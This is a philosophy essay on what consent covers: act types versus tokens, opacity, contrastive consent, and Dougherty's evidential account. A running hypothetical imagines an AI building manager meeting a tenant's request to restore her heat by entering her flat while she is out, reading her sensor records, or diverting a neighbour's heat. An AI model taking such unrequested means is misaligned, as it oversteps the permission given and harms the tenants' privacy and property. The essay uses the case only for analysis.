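# What consent is given to: actions, outcomes, policies and unforeseen means

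## What consent changes, and what it could be given to

When a person consents, they make it permissible for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong them. A patient consents to an operation, a householder lets a visitor in, or an owner lends out a car. Much of the philosophical and legal writing on consent is about what makes it genuine, and so deals with threats, deception, ignorance and mental capacity. A separate question is how much genuine consent covers. Manson notes in *The Scope of Consent* that relatively little work addresses this question in general, although disputes about whether a particular person consented to a particular thing are common.

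It is easy to say what somebody has consented to when they agree to one familiar act. It is harder when they agree to a result and leave another person, or a machine, to work out how to achieve it. They may have consented to the result alone, to certain ways of achieving it, or to a rule of conduct that the other party will follow from then on.

The consent at issue here is *permissive consent*, which Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, characterises as releasing people from duties. The word has other uses. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, points out that a contractor who consents to the terms of a contract takes on duties, and a citizen who consents to the authority of a state allows the state to impose them. Manson also sets aside the official who grants "building consent", because she has to apply planning criteria and her power comes with her post. A private person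 deciding about her own body or belongings does not have to apply such criteria, and may consent for good reasons, for bad ones, or on a whim. The *consent-giver* is the person whose right is at stake, and the *consent-receiver* is the person or system that her consent allows to act.

### A limited exception to a right

Suppose a man wants to borrow his friend's camera. Until she agrees, he has a duty not to take it. Philosophers call this a *directed duty* because he owes it to her in particular. Someone who breaches a directed duty wrongs the person they owe it to, who then has a standing to complain that bystanders lack.

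Her consent cancels the duty for this friend and this camera. She still owns the camera, and she can object if a stranger picks it up or if the friend also takes her car. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation on her ear has allowed a surgeon to cut into her ear, but not her leg, and has not allowed her neighbour to operate at all. Manson says that the consent-giver keeps her rights but makes a limited exception to them, for certain agents and certain acts. The exception can be very narrow. In Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not let anyone else put a needle in her arm, or let the doctor hug her.

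Other writers say that consent *waives* a right. This is compatible with saying that it makes an exception to one, though it sounds more drastic. *Conditional Consent* (Chadha 2021) describes a general right over one's person or property as consisting of many specific rights, each against a specific interaction by a specific individual. Consent waives one or more of these and leaves the others in place. The owner of the camera waives her right against this friend's borrowing it and keeps the rest of her general right. Calling this an exception, a waiver or a cancelled duty makes little difference to how much she has consented to.

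Rights over body, property and private information keep other people out, and consent lets a person make exceptions where she chooses. Without consent, as Healey (2022) notes in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, these rights would also keep out the dentist, the friend who offers a hug and the other players in a game of football.

### Not wronging someone, and acting rightly

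Consent can keep an act from wronging the person who consents without making the act right overall. Healey gives the case of two surgeons who freely consent to have sex with each other at a time when both should be in the operating theatre saving a patient's life. Neither surgeon wrongs the other, but they both seriously wrong the patient.

An act can still be wrong after someone consents to it, because it may break a duty to someone else or a general duty. If a woman lets a man eat her salad, but he has promised someone else not to eat it, he doesn't wrong her by eating it, but he breaks his promise to the other person. If the owner of a great painting lets someone destroy it, there may still be a general duty not to destroy great art, even if no individual has a right that the painting survive. In all these cases, the consent-receiver gains what Healey calls a *directed permission*, which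 means that he will not wrong the consent-giver by acting. In an account of consent, "permitted" should have this weaker meaning unless the writer says otherwise.

A surgeon can wrong a patient by performing a procedure the patient consented to. Healey imagines a patient who consents to either of two procedures, where the surgeon believes that one would be much better for her. Performing the worse one would wrong her because, although her consent removed the surgeon's duty not to cut her, the surgeon would still breach a separate duty of care to choose well.

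The need for consent does not depend on harm either. Someone who borrows a car while its owner is on holiday, drives it carefully and returns it with a full tank leaves the owner no worse off, but most people will still think he wronged her. Someone who buys the last seats in a cinema may set back the interests of a person who badly needed to see the film, but he needs nobody's consent. Healey concludes that consent operates on rights, and only indirectly on interests. He explains this by the reasons that a right gives other people. A patient's right over her body gives a surgeon a reason not to operate, and also a reason to disregard certain considerations, such as the good the operation would do her. When she consents, the surgeon may weigh that benefit against the pain. The consent itself does not give the surgeon a reason to operate, just as my allowing you to touch my knee does not give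 you a reason to touch it.

Much confusion comes from expecting consent to do more than this. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, agrees with Dougherty that consent is "not a moral panacea", and complains that writers who notice something bad about an act tend to invent a new condition on consent to account for it. The warning applies equally to plans. A plan may be foolish, or unfair to a third party, even if the consent-giver allowed everything in it.

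### Power, content and scope

Manson keeps apart three things that ordinary talk about "what she consented to" tends to merge.

The *power* to consent is a person's standing ability to release others from duties. It normally extends only to duties that others owe to her. Parents hold it on behalf of their own young children but not other people's. It can also vary with a person's capacities. Someone with dementia, for example, may be able to decide whether a neighbour comes into the house but not whether to have major surgery.

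The *content* of an act of consent is what the consent-giver says or intends that another person may do. Manson expresses it with "may", as in "you may borrow my camera", where the content is about the hearer borrowing the speaker's camera. The *scope* of the consent is the set of actions it in fact makes permissible.

Content and scope often match, so people rarely notice the difference. Manson separates them with a case of coercion. A man threatens to kill the owner of a prize motorbike unless she signs a form that reads "B may take my prize motorbike". The form has a definite content, which is B's taking the motorbike, but its scope is empty because a signature obtained by such a threat permits nothing. In Chadha's example the mismatch is only partial. Penelope owns a car and wrongly believes that she also owns a pen, which belongs to Rex. She tells Quintin that he may borrow the car and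 use the pen. The content of her consent includes both objects, but its scope includes only the car, because she had no right over the pen to waive.

Scope can also be wider than what the consent-giver had in mind. The owner of the camera may have no idea which pictures her friend will take, and he does not have to ask her before each one. How far this goes is disputed. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, asks whether a friend who has permission to stay in a woman's summer home may also bring a partner or a dog. The rival answers appeal to what she intended, to what the two of them managed to communicate, or to the evidence about how to interpret her.

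The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual account for medicine, on which consent is valid when the person giving it has the capacity to decide, has enough information and acts voluntarily. Chadha treats validity as one of three requirements: a person must give consent, the consent must be valid, and the act must fall within its scope. A patient may validly consent to an internal examination with a medical instrument. If the doctor uses the occasion for a sexual act, her consent is still valid, but the act is outside its scope. In the motorbike case the consent is invalid, so the question of which acts fall within its scope does not arise. Invalid consent permits nothing, whereas valid consent with a narrow scope still permits whatever lies inside it. Specialists can confuse validity with scope. Chadha notes that some readers have taken an earlier argument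 of Dougherty's about deception to concern validity, when it concerned scope.

The two questions are connected at one point. Millum and Bromwich argue that a consent-giver needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party is asking her to permit. Applying the third condition requires some view about what sort of thing a person permits when she consents.

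### What a consent set might contain

The scope of a person's consent can be treated as a *consent set*, a formal set of the acts, outcomes or policies they have agreed to. The table lists the possible members, using the loan of the camera as an example.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Act type | A kind of act, of which there can be many performances | Borrowing the camera |
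| Act token | One dated performance of an act, with all its details | The friend's lifting the camera off its shelf at 9.10 on Saturday, with his left hand |
| Outcome | The state of the world at the end of a course of action, without the route that led to it | On Sunday night the camera is back on the shelf and the friend has his photographs |
| Trajectory | The full sequence of states and actions from start to end | Everything that happens, and everything the friend does, from Saturday morning to Sunday night |
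| Plan | A sequence of actions that someone chooses in order to reach a goal | Collect the camera, take the train to the coast, photograph the birds, bring the camera back |
| Policy | A rule that settles what to do in every situation that may arise | Take the camera whenever the owner is not using it and the weather is dry; otherwise leave it |

The distinction between type and token comes from metaphysics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* describes its uses in linguistics, science and everyday life. The friend has a plan before he sets out, while the trajectory includes whatever happens along the way, such as a cancelled train, so the same plan can lead to many trajectories. A policy is more general than a plan because it also settles what the friend will do on weekends that nobody has thought about yet.

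A *means* is a step someone takes to reach the goal of a plan, and a *side effect* is an effect that serves no part of the plan. Taking the camera to the coast is a means to photographing the birds, and the wear on the shutter is a side effect. *Granularity* is how finely a description divides up possible conduct. "Borrowing the camera" is coarser than "borrowing the camera for a weekend at the coast", and one could always add more detail.

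The philosophical literature's default is for a consent set to range over actions. Manson describes scope as a set of actions tied to particular agents, and Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defines it as the range of actions that someone permits by giving consent. This fits when a person's words name an act, as in the camera and operation examples. But people also say yes to results and to standing arrangements, and in those cases it matters what the set contains. A set that contains only outcomes permits every route to those outcomes. A set of trajectories can distinguish any two routes, but no one who lends a camera has looked through the possible trajectories and picked out the acceptable ones.

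### Ana's heating

The heating in Ana's rented flat has stopped working. Her landlord runs the building through an AI manager that can book technicians, issue keys, read the sensors in each room and control how heat flows between flats. It asks Ana whether she wants the problem fixed, and she answers, "Yes, get my heating working by Friday evening." The manager could do this in three ways.

- **Plan 1.** It sends a technician at a time that Ana confirms.
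- **Plan 2.** It sends a technician in with the master key while Ana is at work.
- **Plan 3.** It reads a year of records from the sensors in Ana's rooms, and diverts heat to her flat from the flat of her neighbour, Ben.

All three plans leave Ana's flat at 20 °C at 18:00 on Friday. Suppose Ana is competent, nobody pressured her, and she understood the question, so her consent is clearly valid. Suppose also that she pictured something like Plan 1 when she agreed, and did not think of the master key, the sensor records or Ben's heat. To the extent that a plan relies on these, it uses *unforeseen means*, which are means the consent-giver had not thought of when she agreed to the goal. An AI system may not be able to owe anyone a duty, but the landlord who put it in charge of the building can, so we can still ask which duties Ana's answer released him from.

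How similar the three plans are depends on what one compares. On Friday evening, the temperature in Ana's living room would be the same under all three. The state of the whole building would differ, because under Plan 3 some of the heat in Ana's flat has come from Ben's, so even a comparison of outcomes depends on how much of the world one includes. The trajectories differ from the manager's first step. "Getting the heating working" is a coarse description of an act type that might cover all three plans, while "entering a tenant's flat in her absence" applies to one of them and "reading a tenant's sensor records" to another. Ana named a result and a deadline in her answer, and Ben took no part in the conversation.

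## Consent to actions: kinds of act under a description

Manson argues that the owner consented to an act type, borrowing the camera, rather than to the friend's particular act of taking it (an act token). Suppose the friend was wearing a tie with pictures of eagles on it. Any change of detail gives a different token, so if he had worn a tie with beagles instead, his taking the camera would have been a different token. But the owner would have had no more to complain about. His act is permissible because it is an instance of the type she consented to.

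The timing also supports this. When she says yes, there is no token act yet for her to consent to. If the friend falls ill and never comes, there never will be one, but he still had her permission.

Consent to a type of act permits an enormous number of possible acts, but it still excludes others. Manson uses a request for five red apples to answer the worry that such consent is a blank cheque. A shopkeeper can meet the request with any five red apples in the shop, but not with four apples or with green ones. Likewise, someone who borrows a car may turn left or right at each junction without ringing the owner, and someone who gives tissue to a research store can permit studies that nobody has designed yet without permitting the police to use her data.

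One can therefore define a consent set by a condition instead of listing its members. For example, the set might contain every act in which this friend borrows this camera. Finding the right condition is the difficult part.

### The Scottish syringe

Every particular act belongs to many types. Millum and Bromwich describe a blood test in several ways, from "Doing something to someone's body" to the speed and compass direction of a steel tube as it meets the skin. A description could also mention the purpose of the test or the risk of a bruise. All of these can be true of the same act, as can descriptions that perhaps neither party could follow, such as one of what the molecules are doing.

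In Manson's example, a patient agrees to let a clinician take her blood. The clinician uses a syringe that comes from Scotland, which the patient doesn't know. The clinician has taken blood, and has also taken blood with a Scottish syringe. Hardly anyone would say that the clinician wronged her, but it is hard to explain why not.

The view that a person permits only what she intends to permit implies that everyone who acts on another person's consent wrongs them, because every act has features that neither party knows about. The patient did not know that the syringe was Scottish, so she did not intend to permit the use of a Scottish syringe, and on this view the clinician wronged her. The view does give the right result when a woman has sex in the dark with a man she mistakes for her partner. He wrongs her because she intended to permit sex with her partner, not with him.

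A more promising test is whether the patient would still have consented if she had known where the syringe came from. She would have, so its origin makes no difference. But Manson thinks this test also fails, because people often have good reason to regret consent that was effective. He imagines a woman who consents to casual sex with a man who wrongly takes it as the start of a relationship and pesters her for weeks. She would have refused if she had known he would do this. She can complain about the pestering, but she did consent to the sex.

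Millum and Bromwich describe a case that raises the same problem. Miguel, who has lung cancer, joins a trial of an experimental injection. Beards make him extremely anxious, and nobody has told him that the scientist in charge of the trial has a bushy one. He would have refused if he had known, but his consent still seems valid. They argue that this is because his doctor had no reason to think the beard would matter to him, so she was not using her silence to steer his decision. If she had kept quiet about a risk she knew of, his consent would have been invalid because of how she had controlled his choice, not merely because he would have chosen differently.

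### Which descriptions need consent

Manson takes his own answer from criminal law, where *mens rea* ("a guilty mind") is the state of mind a person must have to be guilty of an offence. Someone who deliberately sticks a needle into a stranger has a guilty mind because he knows he is puncturing another person's skin. It does not matter whether he knows who made the needle, because there is no rule about that.

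Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, proposed that consent has the same structure. Under her "first identity thesis", the consent-giver must intend just those features of the act that the other party would have to be culpable about if she had not consented. Lawyers call these features the material elements of the offence. If the offence requires knowledge, the consent-giver must have as her purpose whatever the defendant would have to know. Trespass involves entering someone else's property, so a host who invites a guest to dinner must intend that he enter her house, but she need not intend that he do so in brown shoes.

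Manson adapts this to the scope of consent. The moral background already settles which types of act need somebody's consent. Puncturing a living person's skin needs consent. Taking blood, under that description alone, does not, because a researcher could scrape 20,000-year-old blood off a cave wall. Using something made in Scotland doesn't need consent either, and is forbidden only when the same act is also of a forbidden type, like puncturing skin. So the patient has to know that the clinician will puncture her skin and intend to make an exception for that, but she does not have to know or intend anything about where the syringe was made. Her consent covers the acts that need her consent, that she has the power to permit, and that she intends to permit, and it covers them only for the people she intends to let do them.

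This is a better answer than either test Manson rejects, because it explains why most of what we don't know about an act doesn't invalidate our consent to it. Millum and Bromwich reach a similar view by asking what consent is for. They say that consent changes the boundary between two people's rights, so the right description of the act is the one from which both people can tell how that boundary will move.

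How finely to divide acts into types remains a problem. In another of Millum and Bromwich's cases, Vincent agrees to let a doctor put a needle in his arm for a muscle biopsy, imagining an ordinary hypodermic. The doctor uses a gun needle, which is so much wider that he would have refused if he had seen it. Vincent has a right against people sticking things into his arm, but it is not obvious whether, for the purposes of this right, inserting the two needles counts as one type of act or two. Millum and Bromwich's solution depends on what Vincent and the doctor communicated. If he took her to mean any medical needle, he has permitted the gun needle. If he took her to mean a hypodermic while she meant medical needles in general, he has permitted only the hypodermic. If he took her to mean a hypodermic while she meant a gun needle, he has permitted nothing.

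Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, also rely on the conventions of language to decide which act a person agreed to. They argue that some people who have sex after being deceived have given valid consent, but to a different type of sex act from the one that took place. On their view, secretly removing a condom changes the type of act, but a white lie does not. The deceived person therefore need not have lost her ability to consent or used it badly.

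Manson himself raises a further complication with the case of a patient who has a phobia of Scottish things and tells the clinician, "You may not take blood if the syringe is from Scotland." Nobody had a duty to avoid Scottish syringes before she spoke, but now the clinician would wrong her by using one. A clinician who does not know where the syringe came from ought to find out before going ahead. So the list of features that matter cannot be fixed in advance, because a consent-giver can add to it.

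The patient has made a smaller exception to her right than she could have. This does not create a general rule against Scottish goods, and the clinician may use the same syringe on someone else. The clinician can also try to talk the patient out of the restriction, or decline to take blood on those terms. If the patient keeps quiet about her phobia, whether the clinician wrongs her by using the syringe depends on whether private intentions or public meanings determine the scope of consent.

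### Saying yes under one description

The syringe case is about features that nobody has thought of, but sometimes a person would consent to an act under one true description and refuse it under another. Onora O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, explains this by classing consent as a *propositional attitude*, an attitude to a proposition, like belief, hope or fear. Such attitudes are *opaque*, which means that replacing one description of a thing with another can make a true report of the attitude false. A woman may believe that her neighbour is honest without believing that the local burglar is honest, even if her neighbour is the burglar. In the same way, O'Neill says, consent is given to propositions that describe limited aspects of a situation, and does not transfer even to closely related propositions.

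In *Consent and Normativity*, Hurtig says that when he lets someone borrow his hammer, he is not letting them borrow an offensive weapon, although a hammer can be one. In *Consent and Concepts*, Hodges (2020) describes Martha, who consents to her girlfriend Jane driving her home. Jane is drunk, and we can suppose that Martha does not know how much Jane has had. Martha has not consented to a drunk driver driving her home.

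A longer consent form covers more descriptions of an operation, but there are always others that it doesn't mention. O'Neill (2003) argues in *Some limits of informed consent* that complete, wholly specific consent is an illusion. Manson and O'Neill add in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

Opacity is a problem for anyone who wants to represent consent as a set of act tokens. What belongs to a set does not depend on how we describe it. Let *S* be Martha's consent set, let *j* be Jane's driving her home that night, and let *d* be the drunk driver's driving her home that night. Then:

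*If j ∈ S and j = d, then d ∈ S.*

Since Jane is the drunk driver, *j* and *d* are the same drive, so if the set contains one, it contains the other. But Martha seems to have consented to the drive under the first description and not under the second.

Manson's distinction between agreeing and permitting helps with part of this. He says that we can permit something we don't know about, but we cannot agree to it. The patient did not agree to a Scottish syringe, but she permitted an act that involved one. Agreeing is opaque and belongs with the content of consent. A consent set is supposed to give the scope of consent, and in the syringe case it can properly contain the act under all its descriptions.

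In Martha's case this is not enough, because the doubt is about the permission itself. Jane endangers Martha by driving drunk, and she plausibly owes Martha a duty not to do so without her knowledge. So being driven by a drunk driver passes Hurd's test for a description that matters, whereas the origin of a syringe does not. If we include the drive in the set, we seem to excuse Jane, but if we exclude it, we seem to say that Martha never let Jane drive her home.

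### How many acts there are

One might try to avoid the problem by denying that *j* and *d* are the same act. Philosophers of action disagree about when two descriptions refer to the same act.

Donald Davidson, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), describes someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson holds that this person has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), would count four acts, because he takes an act token to be a particular person's having a particular property at a particular time, and flipping a switch is a different property from alerting a prowler. He points out that the person turned on the light *by* flipping the switch, but did not flip the switch by turning on the light. If flipping the switch and turning on the light were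 the same act, it would be hard to see why this relation holds in only one direction.

On Davidson's count, Jane performs a single act that night, and a set of tokens must either contain it or not. This is simple and suits the syringe case, but the set does not include the description under which Martha said yes. To find out whether the drive belongs in the set, we have to look outside it, at what Martha agreed to and which of her rights she waived.

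On Goldman's count, Jane's driving Martha home and her driving Martha home drunk are different tokens, so the set can contain the first without the second. That fits Martha's attitude better. But while Jane is drunk she can't perform the first without performing the second, and she still needs to know whether she may start the car. The syringe also becomes a problem again. Taking blood with a Scottish syringe is now a separate act, which the patient never agreed to, so if her set contains only the acts she agreed to, the clinician has acted outside it. To avoid this, we would have to add that an act outside the set matters only if it would breach one of her rights, which is Hurd's answer again. Goldman's acts are also still less fine-grained than a person's attitudes. Someone might agree to give half a litre of blood and balk at "five hundred millilitres", though these are surely the same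 property.

So a set of tokens is not sufficient by itself on either way of counting. One drive can bear on two duties, which settles Jane's case. Martha released Jane from the duty not to take her anywhere without her permission, but not from the duty not to endanger her by driving drunk. Healey's surgeon likewise still owed a duty of care to a patient who had consented. A consent set could therefore record either which duty each permission cancels or the act types, from which the tokens would follow.

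### Consent to one thing rather than another

Hodges has a different explanation of why Martha's consent does not carry over. He argues that consent is always to one thing *rather than* another, and he models it on the verb "prefer". If we hear that John prefers Thai food, we do not know what this means until we know what he prefers it to, though the conversation usually makes this obvious. Hodges thinks that consent similarly relates a person, a situation, and a set of alternatives to that situation.

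Some of his evidence is linguistic. We naturally say that Jane consented to paying the fine rather than going to jail. Stress can also change what a report of consent means. I can consent to be driven *home* without consenting to be *driven* home, if we were discussing where I should go and not how I should get there.

The more interesting evidence comes from cases where people seem both to have consented and not to have consented. Tom, a police officer, suspects that a student, Alice, is selling drugs, but he has too little evidence for a warrant. He tells her there may be a bomb in her apartment, she says she consents to a search, and he finds drugs. Alice can admit that she said "I consent to a search" and still deny that she consented to the search he wanted. According to Hodges, she consented to a search for a bomb rather than the risk of an explosion, but not to a search for drugs rather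 than no search. Hodges treats Martha's case the same way. When we ask whether she agreed that Jane should drive, the alternatives are other drivers, or not going home by car. When we ask whether she agreed that Jane should drive drunk, the alternatives include Jane driving sober.

Hodges also sketches how the alternatives could determine which situations a consent covers. Someone who consents to *X* rather than the alternatives *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on gives up the right to object to a situation *s* if *s* is similar enough to *X*, and also

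*s is more similar to X than to any of X₁, X₂, …*

For example, a person who consents to a lift from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to New York can still object if the driver goes via Seattle. But she may have no right to object if the car breaks down in New Haven, even though she never reaches New York. The sketch also gives a rule for when one consent includes another. Consent to being caressed rather than left alone includes consent to some ways of being touched, such as an attempted caress that turns into a scratch, but not to a punch.

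Hodges offers this only as a toy model, and he raises a problem for it himself. A massage is more like a caress than like being left alone, so consent to a caress would seem to cover a massage. He suggests adjusting the measure of similarity, or saying that massage was already a tacit alternative. Both replies seem reasonable to me, but they mean that we cannot use the model to work out what someone permitted until we have decided which similarities matter, and we usually decide that by asking what she permitted.

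Another question is whose alternatives count. Hodges gives the example of John, a cancer patient whose doctor offers him radiation or no treatment. John agrees to radiation and later learns that surgery would have worked as well and hurt far less. On the contrastive view, he consented to radiation rather than nothing, but not to radiation rather than surgery. That explains why he is inclined to answer both yes and no when asked whether he consented. But the doctor either wronged him or did not, and this cannot change each time somebody thinks of a new alternative. To specify a consent set, we would need the alternatives under consideration when John agreed and a separate account of the doctor's duty to mention surgery.

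Hodges's examples are mostly about acts, but he prefers to say that people consent to situations, because we consent to things like a system of government or a change in status, which are not obviously acts. He adds that someone who thinks consent is to actions can still accept the contrastive view by building the alternatives into the description of the action.

### Hurtig's doubt

Everyone discussed so far assumes that consent makes some acts permissible, and asks which ones. Hurtig doubts that it makes more than a handful permissible, if any. If he is right, consent sets are almost always empty. He illustrates his argument with a man who considers getting a large tattoo on his face. It will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent. It will upset his friends and family, he will enjoy it only briefly, and the tattooist will make a little money. The man knows all this and consents.

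1. If consent makes an act permissible, it does so by removing a *decisive reason* against it. Before the consent, the balance of all the reasons is against the act, and afterwards it is not. Hurtig calls this the Transformation Thesis.
2. Consent is valid only if the consent-giver is competent, knows all the relevant facts, and acts voluntarily.
3. The reasons for and against an act always favour one side. Hurtig assumes this for simplicity.
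4. If the reasons favour the act, there is no decisive reason against it for consent to remove. If they are against the act and the person refuses, there is no consent. So consent can make a difference only when the reasons are against the act and the person consents anyway.
5. In that case, either the person knows that the reasons are against the act or he doesn't. If he doesn't know, he is missing a relevant fact. If he does know, he is acting against his own better judgement, which shows that he is not fully competent. His consent is invalid either way.

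So consent can never, or only very rarely, have the effect described in the Transformation Thesis. Hurtig calls this the *application problem*.

We might object to the last premise by saying that the man needs to know only the ordinary facts about the tattoo, not that they add up to a decisive reason against it. Hurtig replies that it is ad hoc to leave this fact out, and that someone who knows how bad the tattoo will be and wants it anyway is either irrational or not competent. We might also object that a little weakness of will does not make anyone incompetent. Hurtig answers that we count severe pain and drunkenness as threats to competence because they are likely to make people irrational. I don't find this convincing. Competence is a threshold that someone can meet while falling well short of perfect rationality. People can validly consent to a second helping of pudding, for example,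 even when they know they will regret it.

The more important mistake is in the first premise. On Healey's account, consent removes a directed duty, and can do so whatever the balance of reasons. Once the man consents, the tattooist does not wrong him by putting needles in his face, even if she would do better to send him home. Her reasons against doing the tattoo may still be decisive, but they no longer include his right. Consent also matters when the reasons favour the act, because even a beneficial operation wrongs a patient who has not agreed to it. Hurtig's argument gives consent no role in such cases.

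Hurtig's second argument is about a patient who refuses a blood transfusion because he believes that God forbids it. The transfusion would be quick and safe and would save his life, so if it is wrong to give it to him, there must be a very powerful reason against it. Hurtig says that this reason is either independent of the patient's consent, in which case it should still be there when he consents, or created by his refusal, in which case he has created a decisive reason from nothing.

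Healey's account also offers a solution to this problem. The reason against the transfusion is the patient's right over his own body. He had that right before anyone asked him, so his refusal leaves the reason in place rather than creating it. That reason need not remain if he consents, because he can waive a right of this kind. So consent sets need not be empty.

### The technician at Ana's door

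Suppose that the AI manager follows Plan 2. On Thursday morning a technician lets himself into Ana's flat with the master key, mends the heating and leaves. All of these are true descriptions of what he did when he came in:

- He took the first step in a repair.
- He entered a flat in blue overalls.
- He entered a tenant's home.
- He entered a tenant's home while she was out.

Under Hurd's test, the overalls, like the origin of the syringe, would matter only if Ana had said so. The test does count the entry into her home as a type of act that needs consent, because a tenant has a right to keep people out, and an uninvited technician would ordinarily breach it. Her absence is harder to classify. If she has only a right against entry without permission, her absence is one more detail, like the size of Vincent's needle. If she also has a right to decide when people come in, or to be there when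 they do, then entering in her absence is a type of act that needs its own consent.

The contrastive view doesn't settle this either. The manager asked Ana whether she wanted the problem fixed, so the alternative was a cold flat. A repair in her absence is much more like a repair than like a cold flat, so her consent might well cover it on Hodges's similarity test. But if someone asks her on Thursday evening whether she agreed to a visit while she was out rather than at home, she can truthfully say that nobody gave her that choice.

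Ana's description doesn't help, because "getting my heating working" doesn't name anything that needs her consent. The landlord would not wrong her merely by warming her radiators. He needs her consent to enter, and she didn't mention entry.

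## What fixes the limits when the agreement does not state them

Most agreements leave most of their limits unstated. Bromwich (2023), in a review of *The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of a woman who lends someone her new car. He may run errands in it but may not enter it in a demolition derby, although she mentioned neither. It is less clear whether he may let his brother drive it or take it abroad, and if he wrongly assumes he may, he uses her car without her permission.

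Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* compares three accounts of what fixes the limits of consent when the agreement does not state them. Each account includes a view of what consent is, a principle that fixes its scope, and an argument for both.

### Intention, communication and evidence

On the *mental account*, a person consents if she has the right state of mind, whether or not anyone else can tell. Woodard sets out the argument from autonomy for this account. Consent matters because it lets people control the moral boundaries around themselves, and they can do this more easily if they only have to make up their minds. There would be little point in controlling whether they consent if they could not also control what they consent to. The account therefore includes the *Permissive Intention Principle*, on which an act is within the scope of a person's consent if and only if she intends to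 release the other person from his duty not to do it, and has no conflicting intention.

Dougherty's chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* describes the content of permissive intentions contrastively, much as Hodges describes consent. An intention divides possible interactions into those the person consenting means to permit and those she does not. This may resolve the case of the Scottish syringe, since a patient can mean to permit ordinary blood tests without thinking about where syringes come from.

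Private willingness still seems not to be enough for consent. In a case of Dougherty's that Ichikawa considers a clear success, an anarchist is happy for anyone to use their property but has never told anybody so. A joyrider breaks into the anarchist's car, drives it around and brings it back. If willingness were consent, the joyrider would have had permission.

The *successful communication account* requires the consent-receiver to understand that the consent-giver is giving permission. The argument for it is that she does not really control what someone does unless he acts because she consented. The corresponding principle of scope is that her consent covers an act when the consent-receiver correctly interprets her behaviour as intended to permit it. Millum and Bromwich took a similar approach to Vincent's biopsy, holding that which needle he had permitted depended on what he and his doctor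 had each understood.

This account implies that someone who leaves a note saying "you can borrow my car" has not consented until her friend reads it. Dougherty finds that counterintuitive. Bromwich thinks it is a strength, because if the note falls behind a shelf and the friend takes the car anyway, he cannot justify himself by appealing to a note he never saw. That is true, but it may show only that he was reckless, not that he lacked permission.

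Dougherty's own *evidential account* requires the consent-giver to do something, but does not require the consent-receiver to notice it. She consents by deliberately expressing her will about how he is to behave, either by giving permission or by issuing a directive such as a request or an invitation. The argument for the account is that consent matters because the consent-receiver can appeal to it to justify his behaviour to her. If you ask a neighbour to walk your dog and later complain that she took it out of your house, she can answer that you asked her to. Her answer relies on evidence of what you meant, because she can't point to a thought in your head.

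### The Due Diligence Principle

Dougherty turns this idea into the *Due Diligence Principle*, whose text Ichikawa gives in full. Let *X* be the consent-giver and *Y* the consent-receiver. *X*'s consent covers *Y*'s doing *A* at time *t* if and only if:

1. *X* gives consent at *t*, or gave it earlier and has not revoked it since;
2. at *t*, the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports interpreting *X* as intending the consent-giving behaviour to apply to *Y*'s doing *A*; and
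3. at *t*, the enhanced reliable evidence sufficiently supports this interpretation too.

Evidence is *reliable* if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can come from conventions, the context, or what the consent-receiver knows about the consent-giver, and no source automatically takes priority over the others.

Woodard takes *available* evidence to be evidence that the consent-receiver could draw on, even if he is unaware of it. Bromwich reads the term the same way, but Ichikawa takes it to mean the relevant evidence that the consent-receiver already has. *Enhanced* evidence is what the consent-receiver would have if he made all the enquiries he has a duty to make. How much support is *sufficient* depends on the situation, including what would happen if he misunderstood.

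The conditions on available and enhanced evidence rule out different faults. Suppose a guest avoids asking his host a question because he expects her to say no. If he had a duty to ask, the enhanced evidence includes the answer she would have given, so he gains nothing by keeping quiet. Now suppose a guest does something without good grounds for thinking that his host would allow it. Her consent does not cover what he did, even if she would have said yes, because the available evidence did not support him.

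### The wrong dog

Woodard tests the accounts by imagining that she tells a friend who is coming to her summer home, "Please, bring your dog!" She believes the dog is a Golden Retriever, but it is a Labrador.

Woodard adds that the host privately intended her friend not to bring a Labrador. This blocks a reply that a defender of the mental account might make, that the host intended to permit whatever dog her friend had and was merely wrong about the breed. The Permissive Intention Principle then implies that the friend wrongs her host by bringing the dog. The successful communication account gives the same result, because the friend cannot correctly interpret her host as intending to permit a Labrador when the host had no such intention.

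Intuitively, though, the friend may bring her dog. The evidential account can explain this, because "your dog" ordinarily means the dog you actually have, and the host gave no sign of meaning anything narrower.

Dougherty calls this the *Mistake Objection*. When public meaning and private intention conflict, public meaning determines what the person has permitted. The objection counts against both rival accounts because they share an *Intention Condition*, on which an act is within the scope of consent only if the consent-giver intends to release the other person from the duty not to do it. In another example, from Bromwich, an owner tells someone he can borrow her car, but only because she wrongly believes it won't start. In a case Ichikawa reports, a deluded man says aloud that someone may take his hat, while trying to forbid it by telepathy.

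The verdict on the Labrador depends on whether the friend had a duty to ask about the breed. If she had asked whether a Labrador was all right, her host would have said no. So if she had a duty to ask, the enhanced evidence would count against her, and the dog would be outside the scope of the consent. The Mistake Objection therefore works only if she had no such duty. This is plausible as long as she had no reason to suspect that the breed mattered. If her host had once told her about being bitten by a Labrador, she should have asked.

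### Control, blame and guidance

Woodard questions why, on the evidential account, people should control whether they consent but not what they consent to. On this account, nobody can consent by accident, because consenting requires a deliberate expression of will, but a person's consent may cover more than she meant it to.

Dougherty recognises the problem and is tentatively willing to allow unintentional consent. Sex is the obstacle, because Dougherty does not think anyone could justify a sexual act by appealing to another person's negligence. Woodard replies that Dougherty's account already allows something close to this. Suppose Alex makes Blake an offer in slang, and Blake accepts because he thinks the phrase means kissing his neck, when it means oral sex. With the right background evidence, the Due Diligence Principle would put oral sex within the scope of Blake's consent.

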